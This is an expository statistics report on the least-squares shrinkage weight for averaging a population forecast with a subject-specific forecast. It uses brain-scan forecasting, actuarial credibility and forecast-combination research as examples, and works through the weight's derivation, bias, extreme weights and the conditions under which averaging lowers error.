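# Combining a Population Forecast with a Subject-Specific Forecast: The Least-Squares Shrinkage Weight and When It Helps

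## The two forecasts and why they are averaged

Many forecasts concern one member of a large group: the size of a brain region at one patient's next scan, the accident costs of one factory, house prices in one city. The subject's own record is usually short, but records from the rest of the group are usually plentiful. A statistician can fit one model to the subject's record and another to the rest of the group's, then take a weighted average of the two forecasts. Actuaries, statisticians and economists have worked for more than a century on how to choose the weight and when the average is more accurate than the subject's own forecast.

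A patient has had four brain scans over several years, and her doctors want to forecast the volume of her hippocampus at her fifth visit. The hippocampus is important for memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. *Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation for Personalized Deep Kernel Regression in Modeling Brain Trajectories* (Tassopoulou, Shou and Davatzikos, 2025) presents a forecasting system for patients like her. The data came from two long-running studies, one of Alzheimer's disease and one of normal ageing, with 9,710 observations of 2,200 people in total. Participants average five observations in the Alzheimer's study and three in the ageing study, so four scans are about as many as anyone can expect.

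### What goes into each model

Tassopoulou and colleagues trained their population model on 1,600 people. Its inputs are the volumes of 145 brain regions at a person's first visit, five background facts (age, sex, education, diagnosis and the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease) and the time in months since that visit. A neural network condenses these 151 numbers into 64. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve with a margin of uncertainty at each point, then turns the 64 into a forecast mean and variance for whatever date the user chooses. The model doesn't use later scans, so two people with identical first visits get identical forecasts, whatever has happened to them since.

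The subject-specific model has its own Gaussian process, whose settings the researchers fit only to the patient's four scans. It also gives a mean and a variance at each date. Her first-visit readings stay the same throughout, so the model's inputs differ only in time, and the model amounts to a curve fitted to four points. The researchers keep the population model's neural network and freeze it, because four scans are too few to train one. Data on other people therefore still influence which inputs the subject-specific model treats as similar, and the errors of the two forecasts may be related.

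Economists face the same choice with simpler models. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare linear regressions for subjects such as cities and price series. An individual regression estimates one city's coefficients from that city's history, while a pooled regression estimates a single set of coefficients from all the cities and applies it to each. In their set-up, every city has its own true coefficients, which vary around a population average, and heterogeneity is how widely they vary. Estimation error, by contrast, is the part of a forecast's error that comes from fitting its model to limited data. It is small for a pooled regression on hundreds of cities but can be large for a regression on one short history.

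### Bias, variance and the case for averaging

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is its squared error, the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast. Squaring treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, and it gives large misses disproportionate weight, so a miss of 0.4 counts four times as much as a miss of 0.2.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the patient's true hippocampal volume at the fifth visit will be 3.0 cubic centimetres. The measured volume will not be exactly 3.0, because the scanner and the conditions of the day add noise that neither model could have predicted. This irreducible noise adds the same amount to every forecast's expected squared error, so we can leave it out of the arithmetic for now.

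If we repeated her history several times, with the same underlying decline but new measurement error in each scan, and refitted the models each time, the forecasts would vary. A forecast's bias is the difference between its average over these repetitions and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the irreducible noise.

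The population forecast hardly changes from one repetition to the next. If it is 3.4 every time, its variance is zero, but it has a bias of 0.4 because this patient's hippocampus is shrinking faster than is usual for people who looked like her at the first visit. Its squared error is therefore 0.16 in every repetition, and more data on other people would not reduce it.

The subject forecast has the opposite problem. A slope estimated from four noisy points is imprecise, and even a small error in it makes the forecast worse the further ahead the curve is extended. Suppose the true value is 3.0 and four repetitions give forecasts of 2.6, 3.3, 2.9 and 3.2. They average 3.0, so the bias is zero, but individual forecasts miss by as much as 0.4, and the mean squared error is 0.075.

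Averaging the two forecasts in each repetition gives 3.0, 3.35, 3.15 and 3.3. Giving the population forecast half the weight halves its bias, which cuts the squared bias to a quarter. Giving the subject forecast half the weight likewise cuts its variance to a quarter. The average contains both kinds of error, but each is reduced enough that the mean squared error falls to about 0.059, lower than for either forecast alone.

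That gain depends on the figures. If the population forecast had been 3.8, the halfway point would have had a mean squared error of about 0.18, more than double that of the subject forecast, and a much smaller weight on the population forecast would have been right. The doctors see only one set of four scans and do not know the true value, so they cannot tell how biased the population forecast is for this patient. Most of the difficulty in choosing a weight comes from not knowing this bias.

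Real forecasts show the same pattern less cleanly. In one healthy participant in the brain study, the volume of the thalamus (a relay region deep in the brain) departed from the population model's prediction, and the combined forecast moved toward the observed course as the number of scans rose from four to seven. Pesaran and colleagues found that forecasts from a subject's own data were "sometimes the best but far more often the worst", while pooled forecasts did better on average but ran a high risk of failing for subjects far from the norm. A subject forecast can also be biased. In short records, least-squares estimates have a small bias when the predictors include past values of the outcome. The Gaussian process in the brain study has a preset mean of zero, so its forecast drifts toward zero at dates unlike any in the patient's record.

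Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, show that in a stable world nothing improves on the forecast from the correct model, and that putting all the information into one model generally beats averaging the forecasts of several. Averaging can help only when a model is wrong, its parameters are badly estimated, or the world changes. The first two problems arise here, because a population model is wrong for most individuals and a subject model is badly estimated. Averaging also works on any two forecasts, however different the models behind them. Hendry and Clements add that it reduces variance only to the extent that the forecasts draw on separate information, so the shared neural network may limit the reduction here.

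Moving a noisy individual estimate part of the way toward a common value is called shrinkage because it shrinks the differences between subjects. If every patient's forecast moves toward the forecast for people like them, the forecasts differ less from one another than forecasts based only on each patient's own record.

### Where the idea came from

Insurers faced this problem by 1918, when the American actuary Albert Whitney described in *The Theory of Experience Rating* how to set an accident premium for a single machine shop. The shop belongs to a class with a known average rate but also has its own accident record, and the two usually disagree. Whitney saw that the weight given to each had to depend on how much of a record the shop had and how widely the true hazards of machine shops differ. If all machine shops were alike, a shop's unusual record would be luck, and the class rate would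 be right for every shop. In life insurance the question does not arise for an individual, because a person dies only once and so has no record to weigh. A patient with one scan is in a similar position, and Tassopoulou and colleagues give such a patient the population forecast alone.

Actuaries called the weight on the shop's own record its credibility, and for decades they calculated it with a simple formula that worked well, though no one could fully explain why. Buhlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, justified the formula by least squares, without assuming that claims follow a particular probability distribution. Buhlmann (1966), in a second paper of the same title, stressed that a method for rating one individual makes sense only in light of the whole portfolio to which that individual belongs. The weight on one record therefore depends on how much the other records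 in the portfolio vary.

In 1961, the statisticians James and Stein proved in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* that shrinking the estimates of three or more separate means can lower their total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. This gave statisticians a reason to take shrinkage seriously as more than an insurer's compromise, although it doesn't guarantee a lower expected error for each subject.

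Bates and Granger did most of the work of extending this idea to forecasts. Their 1969 paper, which Granger (2001) reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts*, took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and weighted them according to their past errors. The combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. They observed that most statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts tried to find the better one and discarded the other, which nearly always threw away useful information. Their method is more general than the patient's problem requires, because neither forecast has to come from a population. It has also proved hard to use well. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that the plain average has often overshadowed the optimal weights in practice, and that the usual explanations centre on error in estimating those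 weights.

Clemen (1989) recounts in *Combining forecasts* that in 1818 Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity, but concluded that nobody could apply it without knowing how the errors were distributed.

### Notation

Write y for the outcome, p for the population forecast and s for the subject forecast. The combined forecast is

c = alpha × p + (1 − alpha) × s,

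where alpha, the shrinkage weight, is the share given to the population forecast. With alpha between 0 and 1 this is a convex combination, meaning a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to one. It always lies between p and s. If both forecasts are too high, c will be too high as well, and no weight in that range can put it right.

The same equation can be rearranged as c = s + alpha × (p − s). The forecaster starts from the subject forecast and moves a fraction alpha of the way to the population forecast. Suppose the patient's subject forecast is 2.9 and her population forecast is 3.4. The gap is 0.5, so an alpha of 0.3 gives a combined forecast of 3.05. If the fifth scan then shows 3.1, the subject forecast was too low by 0.2 and the combined forecast by 0.05.

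| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| y | Outcome | The value that the forecasts are meant to predict |
| p | Population forecast | Forecast from a model fitted to data pooled over many subjects |
| s | Subject forecast | Forecast from a model fitted to the subject's own record |
| alpha | Shrinkage weight | Weight on p: 0 uses only s, 1 uses only p |
| c | Combined forecast | alpha × p + (1 − alpha) × s |
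| d | Gap | p − s |
| r | Subject residual | y − s |
| M_p, M_s | Mean squared errors | Average of (y − p)² and average of (y − s)² |
| C | Error cross-product | Average of (y − p) × (y − s) |
| alpha* | Optimal weight | Weight with the smallest expected squared error, before any restriction to the range 0 to 1 |

The cross-product C is similar to a covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' departures from their own means. A positive covariance means that the two tend to be high together and low together. C uses the errors themselves, without subtracting their means, and equals their covariance whenever at least one of the two forecasts has an average error of zero. C is seldom zero in practice. Irreducible noise in the outcome enters both errors, so even two forecasts with nothing else in common tend to miss in the same direction.

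Actuaries define the weight as the share given to the subject's own record, whereas alpha is the share given to the population forecast. Whitney's z is the weight on the shop's own record, and *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter on insurance pricing, likewise uses "full credibility" for a premium based on claims experience alone. A credibility of 0.3 is therefore an alpha of 0.7. The word "shrinkage" can also mislead. In *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, the weights shrink toward equal shares for all forecasts, and bias and variance refer to how the weights respond to past data. In this report, shrinkage means reducing the distance between the subject's forecast and the population's.

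## Deriving the least-squares weight

Suppose a forecaster has both forecasts and the outcome for each of a series of past dates. The least-squares weight is the single value of alpha that minimizes the combined forecast's total squared error over those dates. Tassopoulou and colleagues derive it in an appendix to the brain-scan study and call it the oracle weight. Calculating it requires the outcomes, which nobody has when making a forecast.

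### Minimising the squared error

At any one date the combined forecast misses by y − alpha × p − (1 − alpha) × s. Collecting the terms that contain alpha gives

y − c = (y − s) − alpha × (p − s) = r − alpha × d.

The subject forecast leaves a residual r, and moving a fraction alpha of the way across the gap takes alpha × d off it. Squaring this and adding up over all the dates gives the total squared error, J:

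J(alpha) = sum(r²) − 2 × alpha × sum(r × d) + alpha² × sum(d²).

The three sums are plain numbers that come from the data, so J is a quadratic in alpha and its graph is a U-shaped curve. Its slope at any point is −2 × sum(r × d) + 2 × alpha × sum(d²). The slope is zero at the bottom of the U, which gives

alpha* = sum(r × d) / sum(d²).

The second derivative of J is 2 × sum(d²). It is positive if the forecasts differ on at least one date, so the stationary point is a minimum.

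Four invented dates show the arithmetic.

| Date | y | s | p | r = y − s | d = p − s | r × d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 11 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 17 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0 | −2 | 11 | 14 |

The weight is 11/14, or 0.786. It gives combined forecasts of 8.57, 11.64, 9.21 and 17. Their squared errors total 9.36, compared with 18 for the subject forecasts and 10 for the population forecasts.

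The ideal weight for date 1 alone is r/d = 3/2, because the population forecast was on the same side of the subject forecast as the outcome but fell short of the outcome. For date 2 it is 2/3, and for date 3 it is −1, because the population forecast was on the opposite side of the subject forecast from the outcome. The least-squares weight is the average of these ratios, with each date weighted by its squared gap, which gives (4 × 3/2 + 9 × 2/3 − 1 × 1)/14 = 11/14. Date 2 has the widest gap and counts nine times as much as date 3. Date 4 has no effect on the result, even though both forecasts were wrong by 2, because both were 17 and any weighting of them gives 17.

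The weight alpha* is also the slope of a regression line. If each date is plotted as a point, with d on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, this is the straight line through the origin that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The line has to pass through the origin because changing the weight cannot change the forecast when the gap is zero. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* list this regression as the Nelson method, for use when both forecasts are unbiased.

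The numerator, sum(r × d), measures how well the gap matches the correction that the subject forecast needed. If it is positive and large relative to sum(d²), the population forecast usually lay above the subject forecast when the subject forecast was too low, and below it when it was too high, so a large alpha reduces the error. A numerator of 11 gives a weight of 0.79 when the squared gaps total 14, but only 0.1 when they total 110. A numerator near zero means that the gap was unrelated to the subject forecast's mistakes, as when the population forecast is just the subject forecast plus unrelated noise. The right weight in that case is zero.

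If the numerator is negative, the population forecast and the observed value tended to lie on opposite sides of the subject-specific forecast, so any move toward the population forecast would have added to the error. A numerator near zero suggests that the population model has nothing useful to add. Tassopoulou and colleagues interpret negative values the same way, but a clearly negative numerator is informative, because moving away from the population forecast would have helped.

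Completing the square in J shows the cost of using some other weight:

J(alpha) = J(alpha*) + sum(d²) × (alpha − alpha*)².

In the example, a plain average of the two forecasts uses a weight of 0.5, which is 0.286 below the best value. This shortfall adds 14 × 0.286², or 1.14, and brings the total to 10.5, slightly worse than the population forecast alone.

### The same weight written in terms of errors

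The gap is the difference between the two forecasts' errors: d = (y − s) − (y − p). Substituting this into the two sums and dividing by the number of dates turns the numerator into M_s − C and the denominator into M_s + M_p − 2C, so

alpha* = (M_s − C) / (M_s + M_p − 2C).

In the example, M_s is 4.5, M_p is 2.5 and C is 1.75, so the formula again gives 2.75/3.5, or 0.786. When neither forecast is biased, M_s and M_p are the error variances, C is the error covariance, and the formula gives the weight that Bates and Granger used.

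The role of C is easier to see after subtracting one half from each side:

alpha* − 1/2 = (M_s − M_p) / (2 × (M_s + M_p − 2C)).

Two equally accurate forecasts get equal weights, whatever the value of C. Otherwise, the more accurate forecast gets more than half. As C rises, the denominator shrinks, which moves the weight further from one half and eventually outside the range 0 to 1.

Irreducible noise does not affect the weight, because it adds the same amount to M_s, M_p and C, and that amount cancels from the numerator and the denominator. If M_s is 1, M_p is 3 and C is 0 without noise, alpha* is 0.25. Noise with a variance of 4 raises them to 5, 7 and 4, and alpha* is still (5 − 4)/(12 − 8), or 0.25. Forecasters sometimes leave out C and use M_s / (M_s + M_p), an option that Bates and Granger suggested, according to Elliott. With the noise included, this shortcut gives 5/12, or 0.42. As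 the noise increases, the shortcut moves closer to weighting the two forecasts equally.

Tassopoulou and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of their two models. Across six brain regions, with three to six scans per patient, it ranged from 0.136 to 0.394. Minimising J takes account of C, so these correlations do not distort the weight, but they do affect the uncertainty of the combined forecast. If each forecast has a variance of 1 and the weight is one half, the combined variance is 0.5 when the errors are independent and about 0.70 when their correlation is 0.394. The simpler formula in the study's main text assumes independence, and in the appendix the researchers recommend adding the missing term.

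### The covariance reading and its condition

Tassopoulou and colleagues go on to describe alpha* as Cov(r, d) / Var(d), the covariance of the residual and the gap divided by the variance of the gap. Textbooks give the same ratio as the slope of an ordinary regression, but an ordinary regression has an intercept and this one does not. Like C, sum(r × d) differs from a covariance because it leaves the means in. Writing r̄ and d̄ for the averages of r and d over n dates,

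sum(r × d) / n = Cov(r, d) + r̄ × d̄, and sum(d²) / n = Var(d) + d̄².

The extra terms disappear if d̄ is zero, whatever the value of r̄. Tassopoulou and colleagues assume that both averages are zero, arguing that one can work with deviations from the means. But subtracting the means changes the problem. A line fitted to the deviations passes through (d̄, r̄) on the original graph and generally misses the origin, so it has an intercept.

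In the four-date example, r averages zero but d averages −0.5, because the population forecast was on average half a unit lower than the subject forecast. Subtracting the means leaves the numerator at 11 but lowers the denominator from 14 to 13, so the ratio becomes 11/13, or 0.846. Using 0.846 in the original formula for c raises the total squared error from 9.36 to 9.41, because this ratio is the best slope only with its intercept, r̄ − 0.846 × d̄, which is 0.423. Adding 0.423 to every combined forecast lowers the total to 8.69.

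The difference is small here, but it can be large for a single patient. If her hippocampus is shrinking faster than the population model expects, the population forecast will be too high at nearly every visit. A subject forecast that follows her own decline will then usually be lower, so the gap will be positive at visit after visit, and there is no reason for it to average zero. Tassopoulou and colleagues' weights are unaffected, since their algorithm minimises J directly. Only the covariance interpretation depends on the assumption.

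### Lasting bias and the regression with a constant

A forecast has a lasting bias if it tends to miss in the same direction across dates. The formula for alpha* counts that bias as error and adjusts the weight to limit its effect. The covariance ratio excludes the bias, on the assumption that an added constant will remove it.

Suppose both forecasts' errors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The covariance ratio is then 0.5 in every case. The next table shows alpha* and the mean squared error of the combined forecast for different average errors. A positive average error means the forecast is too low on average.

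| Average error of p | Average error of s | alpha* | Error using alpha* | Error using 0.5, no constant | Error using 0.5 and a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When only one forecast is biased, alpha* shifts weight toward the other, which recovers part of the loss. When both are too low by the same amount, the bias cancels in the difference between them, so no choice of weight can reduce it. When they are biased in opposite directions, averaging cancels some or all of the bias without a constant term.

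Elliott explains why adding a constant to the combined forecast works so well. The forecast's mean squared error is the variance of its error plus the square of its average error after the constant is added. For any weight, the forecaster can choose a constant that makes the average error zero, so the weight can be chosen to minimise the variance alone. This works when the bias is known and stays the same. If the patient's hippocampus falls further behind the population forecast every year, a constant based on her average past miss will be too small by the fifth visit.

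Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, went further than adding a constant. They also questioned the usual practice of making the weights add up to one. Their most general version regresses the outcome on a constant and both forecasts, and least squares chooses all three coefficients:

y = w0 + w1 × p + w2 × s + error.

Here w1 is no longer a shrinkage weight like alpha, because w2 need not equal 1 − w1. For example, if both forecasts exaggerate the outcome's ups and downs, w1 and w2 can add up to less than one and damp both forecasts. The next table applies each version to the same four dates.

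| Version | Weight on p | Weight on s | Constant | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to one, no constant (alpha*) | 0.786 | 0.214 | none | 9.36 |
| Weights add up to one, with a constant | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.42 | 8.69 |
| Free weights, no constant | 0.780 | 0.218 | none | 9.35 |
| Free weights, with a constant | 0.366 | 0.188 | 5.54 | 0.15 |

The last version has a far lower total squared error than the others, but it fits three adjustable numbers to only four outcomes. If both forecasts for a fifth date were 25, it would give 19.4, and four dates with values between 10 and 15 don't justify departing from two forecasts that agree. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, prove that removing restrictions in this way can never raise the squared error on the data used for fitting,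 so the low total is no evidence that the next forecast will be better.

Free weights have a second drawback, which Zou and colleagues trace to Francis Diebold's work in 1988. If the weights do not add up to one, part of the outcome remains in the combined forecast's error. When the outcome stays high for several periods, the errors then persist too, even if the original forecasts' errors did not. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restricting the weights can make predictions more efficient. In forecasts of US gross national product, the restriction brought small gains.

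For a patient with four scans, the version with one adjustable number is the easiest to defend. Adding a constant becomes attractive when the record is long enough to show that a bias is real and stable.

### Weights below 0 and above 1

The derivation does not restrict alpha*, the weight on the population forecast, to values between 0 and 1. It is negative when C is greater than M_s and above 1 when C is greater than M_p. For unbiased forecasts, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, write the first condition as a correlation between the two forecasts' errors that exceeds the standard deviation of the subject forecast's error divided by that of the population forecast's error. Even at the highest error correlation in the brain study, 0.394, the population forecast's typical error would have to be more than two and a half times the subject forecast's for the weight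 to be negative. An individual patient's weight can still fall outside the range, because it depends on a handful of scans and the forecasts may be biased for that patient.

With a negative weight, the subject forecast lies between the combined forecast and the population forecast. For example, if the subject forecast is 2.9 and the population forecast is 3.4, a weight of −0.2 gives 2.8. A weight of 1.2 gives 3.5, beyond the population forecast. Weights below 0 or above 1 make sense when both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and one misses by more. If the population forecast's error were always exactly twice the subject forecast's, a weight of −1 would give the outcome exactly, because the gap between the forecasts would equal the subject forecast's error in both size and direction. Radchenko and colleagues add that biases in the same direction can make the best weight negative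 even when the errors are otherwise uncorrelated.

They also simulated a case in which a negative weight has an obvious explanation. Each value of a series equals minus half the previous value plus new noise, so the series tends to change sign. One forecast repeats the latest value and has a mean squared error of 4. The other is a quarter of the value before that and has a mean squared error of 1.25. The cross-product of their errors is 1.75, so the best weight on the first forecast is (1.25 − 1.75)/(4 + 1.25 − 3.5), or −0.29. The negative weight moves the combined forecast away from the latest value and lowers the mean squared error to 1.11, of which the noise accounts for 1.

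Most forecasters nevertheless keep weights between 0 and 1, as Tassopoulou and colleagues do in their algorithm. The completed square gives the extra error as sum(d²) × (alpha − alpha*)², which depends only on the distance from alpha*, so the best permitted weight is the one nearest to alpha*. If alpha* is −0.3, the forecaster uses 0, and if it is 1.4, the forecaster uses 1. With two forecasts, calculating alpha* and then moving it to the nearer endpoint if it falls outside the range gives the same answer as searching only within the range. This shortcut generally fails with three or more forecasts. Zou and colleagues note that no simple formula exists in that case, because it is unclear in advance which weights will end up at a limit.

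The restriction reduces accuracy when the best weight is outside the range. Its main benefit is to limit the harm from a badly estimated weight. Radchenko and colleagues regard zero as an arbitrary lower limit. In their simulated series, with 30 observations for estimating the weight, the best lower limit was −0.26. In forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, allowing slightly negative weights sometimes improved accuracy by more than 10% compared with a limit of zero. However, those combinations used many forecasters' predictions for the same economy, which resemble one another much more than a population forecast and a subject forecast usually do. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters in a similar American survey, Elliott found only one pair whose errors were negatively correlated, and the most common correlations were close to 1.

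### When the two forecasts nearly agree

If p and s are identical on every date, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Every weight then produces the same combined forecast, so the forecaster cannot use the past record to choose one. If the two forecasts might differ later, the forecaster needs some other basis for the weight.

Small gaps cause more trouble than zero gaps, because the formula still gives an answer. If the gaps in the four-date example were a tenth of their size (0.2, −0.3, −0.1 and 0), the numerator would fall to 1.1 and the denominator to 0.14, so alpha* would rise from 0.786 to 7.86. The weight would also be ten times as sensitive to the data. Changing the first outcome from 10 to 9 would lower alpha* by 0.14, to 0.64, with the original gaps, but by 1.43, to 6.43, with the small gaps.

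When the two forecasts are similar, a small change in their errors can reverse the sign of the weight. If M_s is 1.00, M_p is 1.02 and C is 1.005, the denominator is only 0.01 and alpha* is −0.5. Exchanging the two mean squared errors changes each by about 2%, but alpha* becomes 1.5.

An extreme weight does little harm while the gap between the two forecasts is small, because the weight multiplies that gap, but it becomes dangerous as the gap grows. At a gap of 2, a weight of 7.86 would shift the forecast by almost 16 units, on a series whose recorded values range from 10 to 15. Limiting the weight to between 0 and 1 would reduce it to 1 and the shift to 2 units.

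## When moving toward the population forecast lowers error

Moving part of the way from the subject forecast to the population forecast lowers expected squared error if the error cross-product, C, is smaller than the subject forecast's mean squared error, M_s, and the move is not too large. Both conditions follow from the shape of the error curve. Write L(alpha) for the combined forecast's expected squared error at a given weight, and E[d²] for the expected squared gap between the two forecasts. The completed square, with expected values in place of totals, becomes

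L(alpha) = L(alpha*) + (alpha − alpha*)² × E[d²].

The expected squared error is a parabola in the weight, with its lowest point at alpha*. The expected squared gap between the two forecasts, M_s + M_p − 2C, determines how steeply the error rises on either side. A weight that is 0.1 too high raises the error exactly as much as one that is 0.1 too low.

Both original forecasts lie on the curve. The subject forecast is at alpha = 0, where the error is M_s, and the population forecast is at alpha = 1, where the error is M_p. Subtracting the minimum from each gives the most that averaging can save:

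gain over the subject forecast = alpha*² × E[d²]

gain over the population forecast = (1 − alpha*)² × E[d²].

In the four-date example, the average squared gap is 3.5 and alpha* is 0.786. The best average therefore has a mean squared error of 2.34, which is 2.16 lower than the subject forecast's 4.5 but only 0.16 lower than the population forecast's 2.5.

### How far the weight can miss

A forecaster who uses some other weight saves less. The saving over the subject forecast is then

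M_s − L(alpha) = alpha × (2 × alpha* − alpha) × E[d²].

If alpha* is positive, every weight between 0 and 2 × alpha* gives lower error than the subject forecast. The error curve is symmetric about its minimum at alpha*, so a weight of 2 × alpha* gives the same error as a weight of 0, which is the subject forecast.

Approximate weights work well within this range. Half the best weight and one and a half times the best weight each give three quarters of the maximum gain. Beyond the range, losses grow quickly. Three times the best weight increases error by three times as much as the best weight would have reduced it. A positive weight that is too low never does worse than the subject forecast, which is a reason to err on the low side when the subject forecast is the fallback.

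The invented patient's true hippocampal volume is 3.0. Her subject forecast had a mean squared error of 0.075, excluding irreducible noise, and her population forecast was always 3.4. C is zero because the population forecast's error is constant and the subject forecast's error averages zero. The best weight on the population forecast is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.16), or 0.32, which lowers the error to 0.051. A weight of one half is below the limit of 0.64 and still lowers the error, to 0.059. With a population forecast of 3.8, the best weight falls to 0.10 and the limit to 0.21, so a weight of one half would increase the error.

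A weight also beats the population forecast if it is closer to alpha* than 1 is. When alpha* is less than 1, such weights lie between 2 × alpha* − 1 and 1. In the four-date example, only weights between 0.57 and 1 beat both forecasts, so a plain average falls just outside the range.

### How closely the errors can be related

Multiplying out the parabola shows where the gain comes from:

L(alpha) = M_s − 2 × alpha × (M_s − C) + alpha² × E[d²].

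When the weight is very small, the last term is negligible, so the error falls if C is less than M_s and rises if C is greater. The population forecast's mean squared error appears only in the last term. It limits how far the forecaster should move toward the population forecast, but affects whether to move at all only through C.

A weighted average can beat both forecasts only if alpha* is strictly between 0 and 1, which requires C to be less than both M_s and M_p. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) proves a version of this condition for unbiased forecasts: the correlation between the two errors must be less than the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger.

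Suppose M_s is 4, M_p is 9, and both forecasts are unbiased. The standard deviations of their errors are then 2 and 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

| Error correlation | C | alpha* | Error at alpha* | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.308 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.234 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.143 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 0.667 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | −0.235 | 3.81 | 5.65 |

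At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight cuts the error from 4 to 3.49, a reduction of 13%. A plain average is slightly worse than the subject forecast, because its weight of 0.5 is more than twice the best weight of 0.234. At a correlation of 0.8, any move toward the population forecast raises the error, so a forecaster who keeps the weight between 0 and 1 does best with the subject forecast alone. A weight of −0.235 would lower the error to 3.81, but Machete's condition applies to weights between 0 and 1.

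Bias can remove the gain even when the correlation is low. If the standard deviations and the correlation of 0.3 stay the same, but the subject forecast is too low by 1 on average and the population forecast by 3, then M_s rises to 5, M_p to 18 and C to 4.8, and the best weight drops to 0.015. The correlation is still well below 2/3 because it ignores average errors. Comparing C with M_s includes them, so it is the safer test when a patient's forecasts may both miss in the same direction.

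The possible gain is largest when the two forecasts are about equally accurate. If they are unbiased and have the same error variance, any correlation below 1 between their errors meets the condition, and a plain average cuts the mean squared error by a fraction (1 − correlation)/2. That is 35% at a correlation of 0.3 and 10% at 0.8. If instead M_s is 4, M_p is 100 and the errors are uncorrelated, the best average cuts the error by less than 4%. Pesaran and colleagues expect the same pattern in panel data, where averaging adds less when differences between subjects are very large or very small because one forecast dominates.

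A combination with the best weights is at least as accurate as the most accurate forecast in it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, extends this result to any number of unbiased forecasts with stable error variances. The result assumes that the forecaster knows the best weights.

### A case in which some averaging always helps

Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, reach a stronger conclusion. They study federated learning, in which hospitals or phones train a model together without sharing their data. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know the average effect of a treatment at one hospital. The researcher has one mean from the hospital's own patients and another from elsewhere, such as another hospital's trial or a model trained on data from several other hospitals.

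The local mean is unbiased, so its expected squared error, e0, is just its variance. The outside mean has an expected squared error of e1, which is its variance plus the squared difference between the two true means. Grimberg and colleagues treat the two estimates as independent, so C is zero and the best weight on the outside mean is

alpha* = e0 / (e0 + e1).

The optimal weight on the outside data is positive whenever the local mean has any variance and the other quantities are finite. Some averaging then always helps, however unsuitable the outside data. In the expanded parabola, the benefit is proportional to the weight and the harm is proportional to its square, so the benefit is larger when the weight is small.

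The minimum error is (1 − alpha*) × e0, so the best weight equals the fraction by which the error falls. For example, a best weight of 0.3 cuts the error by 30%. The general gain formula gives the same result when C is zero, because alpha* × E[d²] then equals e0. Grimberg and colleagues also derive the limit of 2 × alpha* and show that any weight below alpha* cuts the error by a fraction larger than the weight.

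The best weight is always positive, but it can be too small to matter. If the local mean has a variance of 1 and the true mean of the outside data is 100 units away, the best weight is at most about 0.0001 and cuts the error by about 0.01%. Any weight above about 0.0002 makes the estimate worse.

The next table gives some of Grimberg and colleagues' numerical examples. Individual observations have the same variance in both groups, and the squared bias is in units of that variance. Each error is divided by the local mean's error, so a value above 1 means that averaging increases the error.

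| Squared bias | Local observations | Outside observations | alpha* | Error at alpha* | Error at 0.2 | Error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | Same as local | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Any number | Six times local | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 5 | Same as local | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 20 | Unlimited | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.64 | 6.50 |
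| 1 | 50 | Unlimited | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.64 | 12.8 |

In the last row, the best possible weight lowers the error by 2%, while a plain average multiplies it by almost 13. Unlimited outside data do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong mean. Small weights are much safer. A weight of 0.2 captures most of the possible gain in the third and fourth rows, and even in the last row it raises the error far less than 0.5 does.

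A researcher who does not know the bias cannot tell which row applies or get a usable weight from the theorem. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, using an arbitrary constant as the second estimate. Averaging a sample mean with the constant helps if the constant happens to be close to the true mean, but no method of estimating a single mean can beat the sample mean for every possible true value. The difference between two independent estimates is a poor guide to the bias, because it is at least as noisy as the unbiased estimate the researcher hoped to improve.

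What the researcher can work out is how much bias a chosen weight would tolerate. Oberst and colleagues use the term bias threshold for the largest bias at which a method still improves on the unbiased estimate. For independent estimates and a fixed weight, the limit of 2 × alpha* becomes

squared bias < (2 / alpha − 1) × e0 − variance of the outside estimate.

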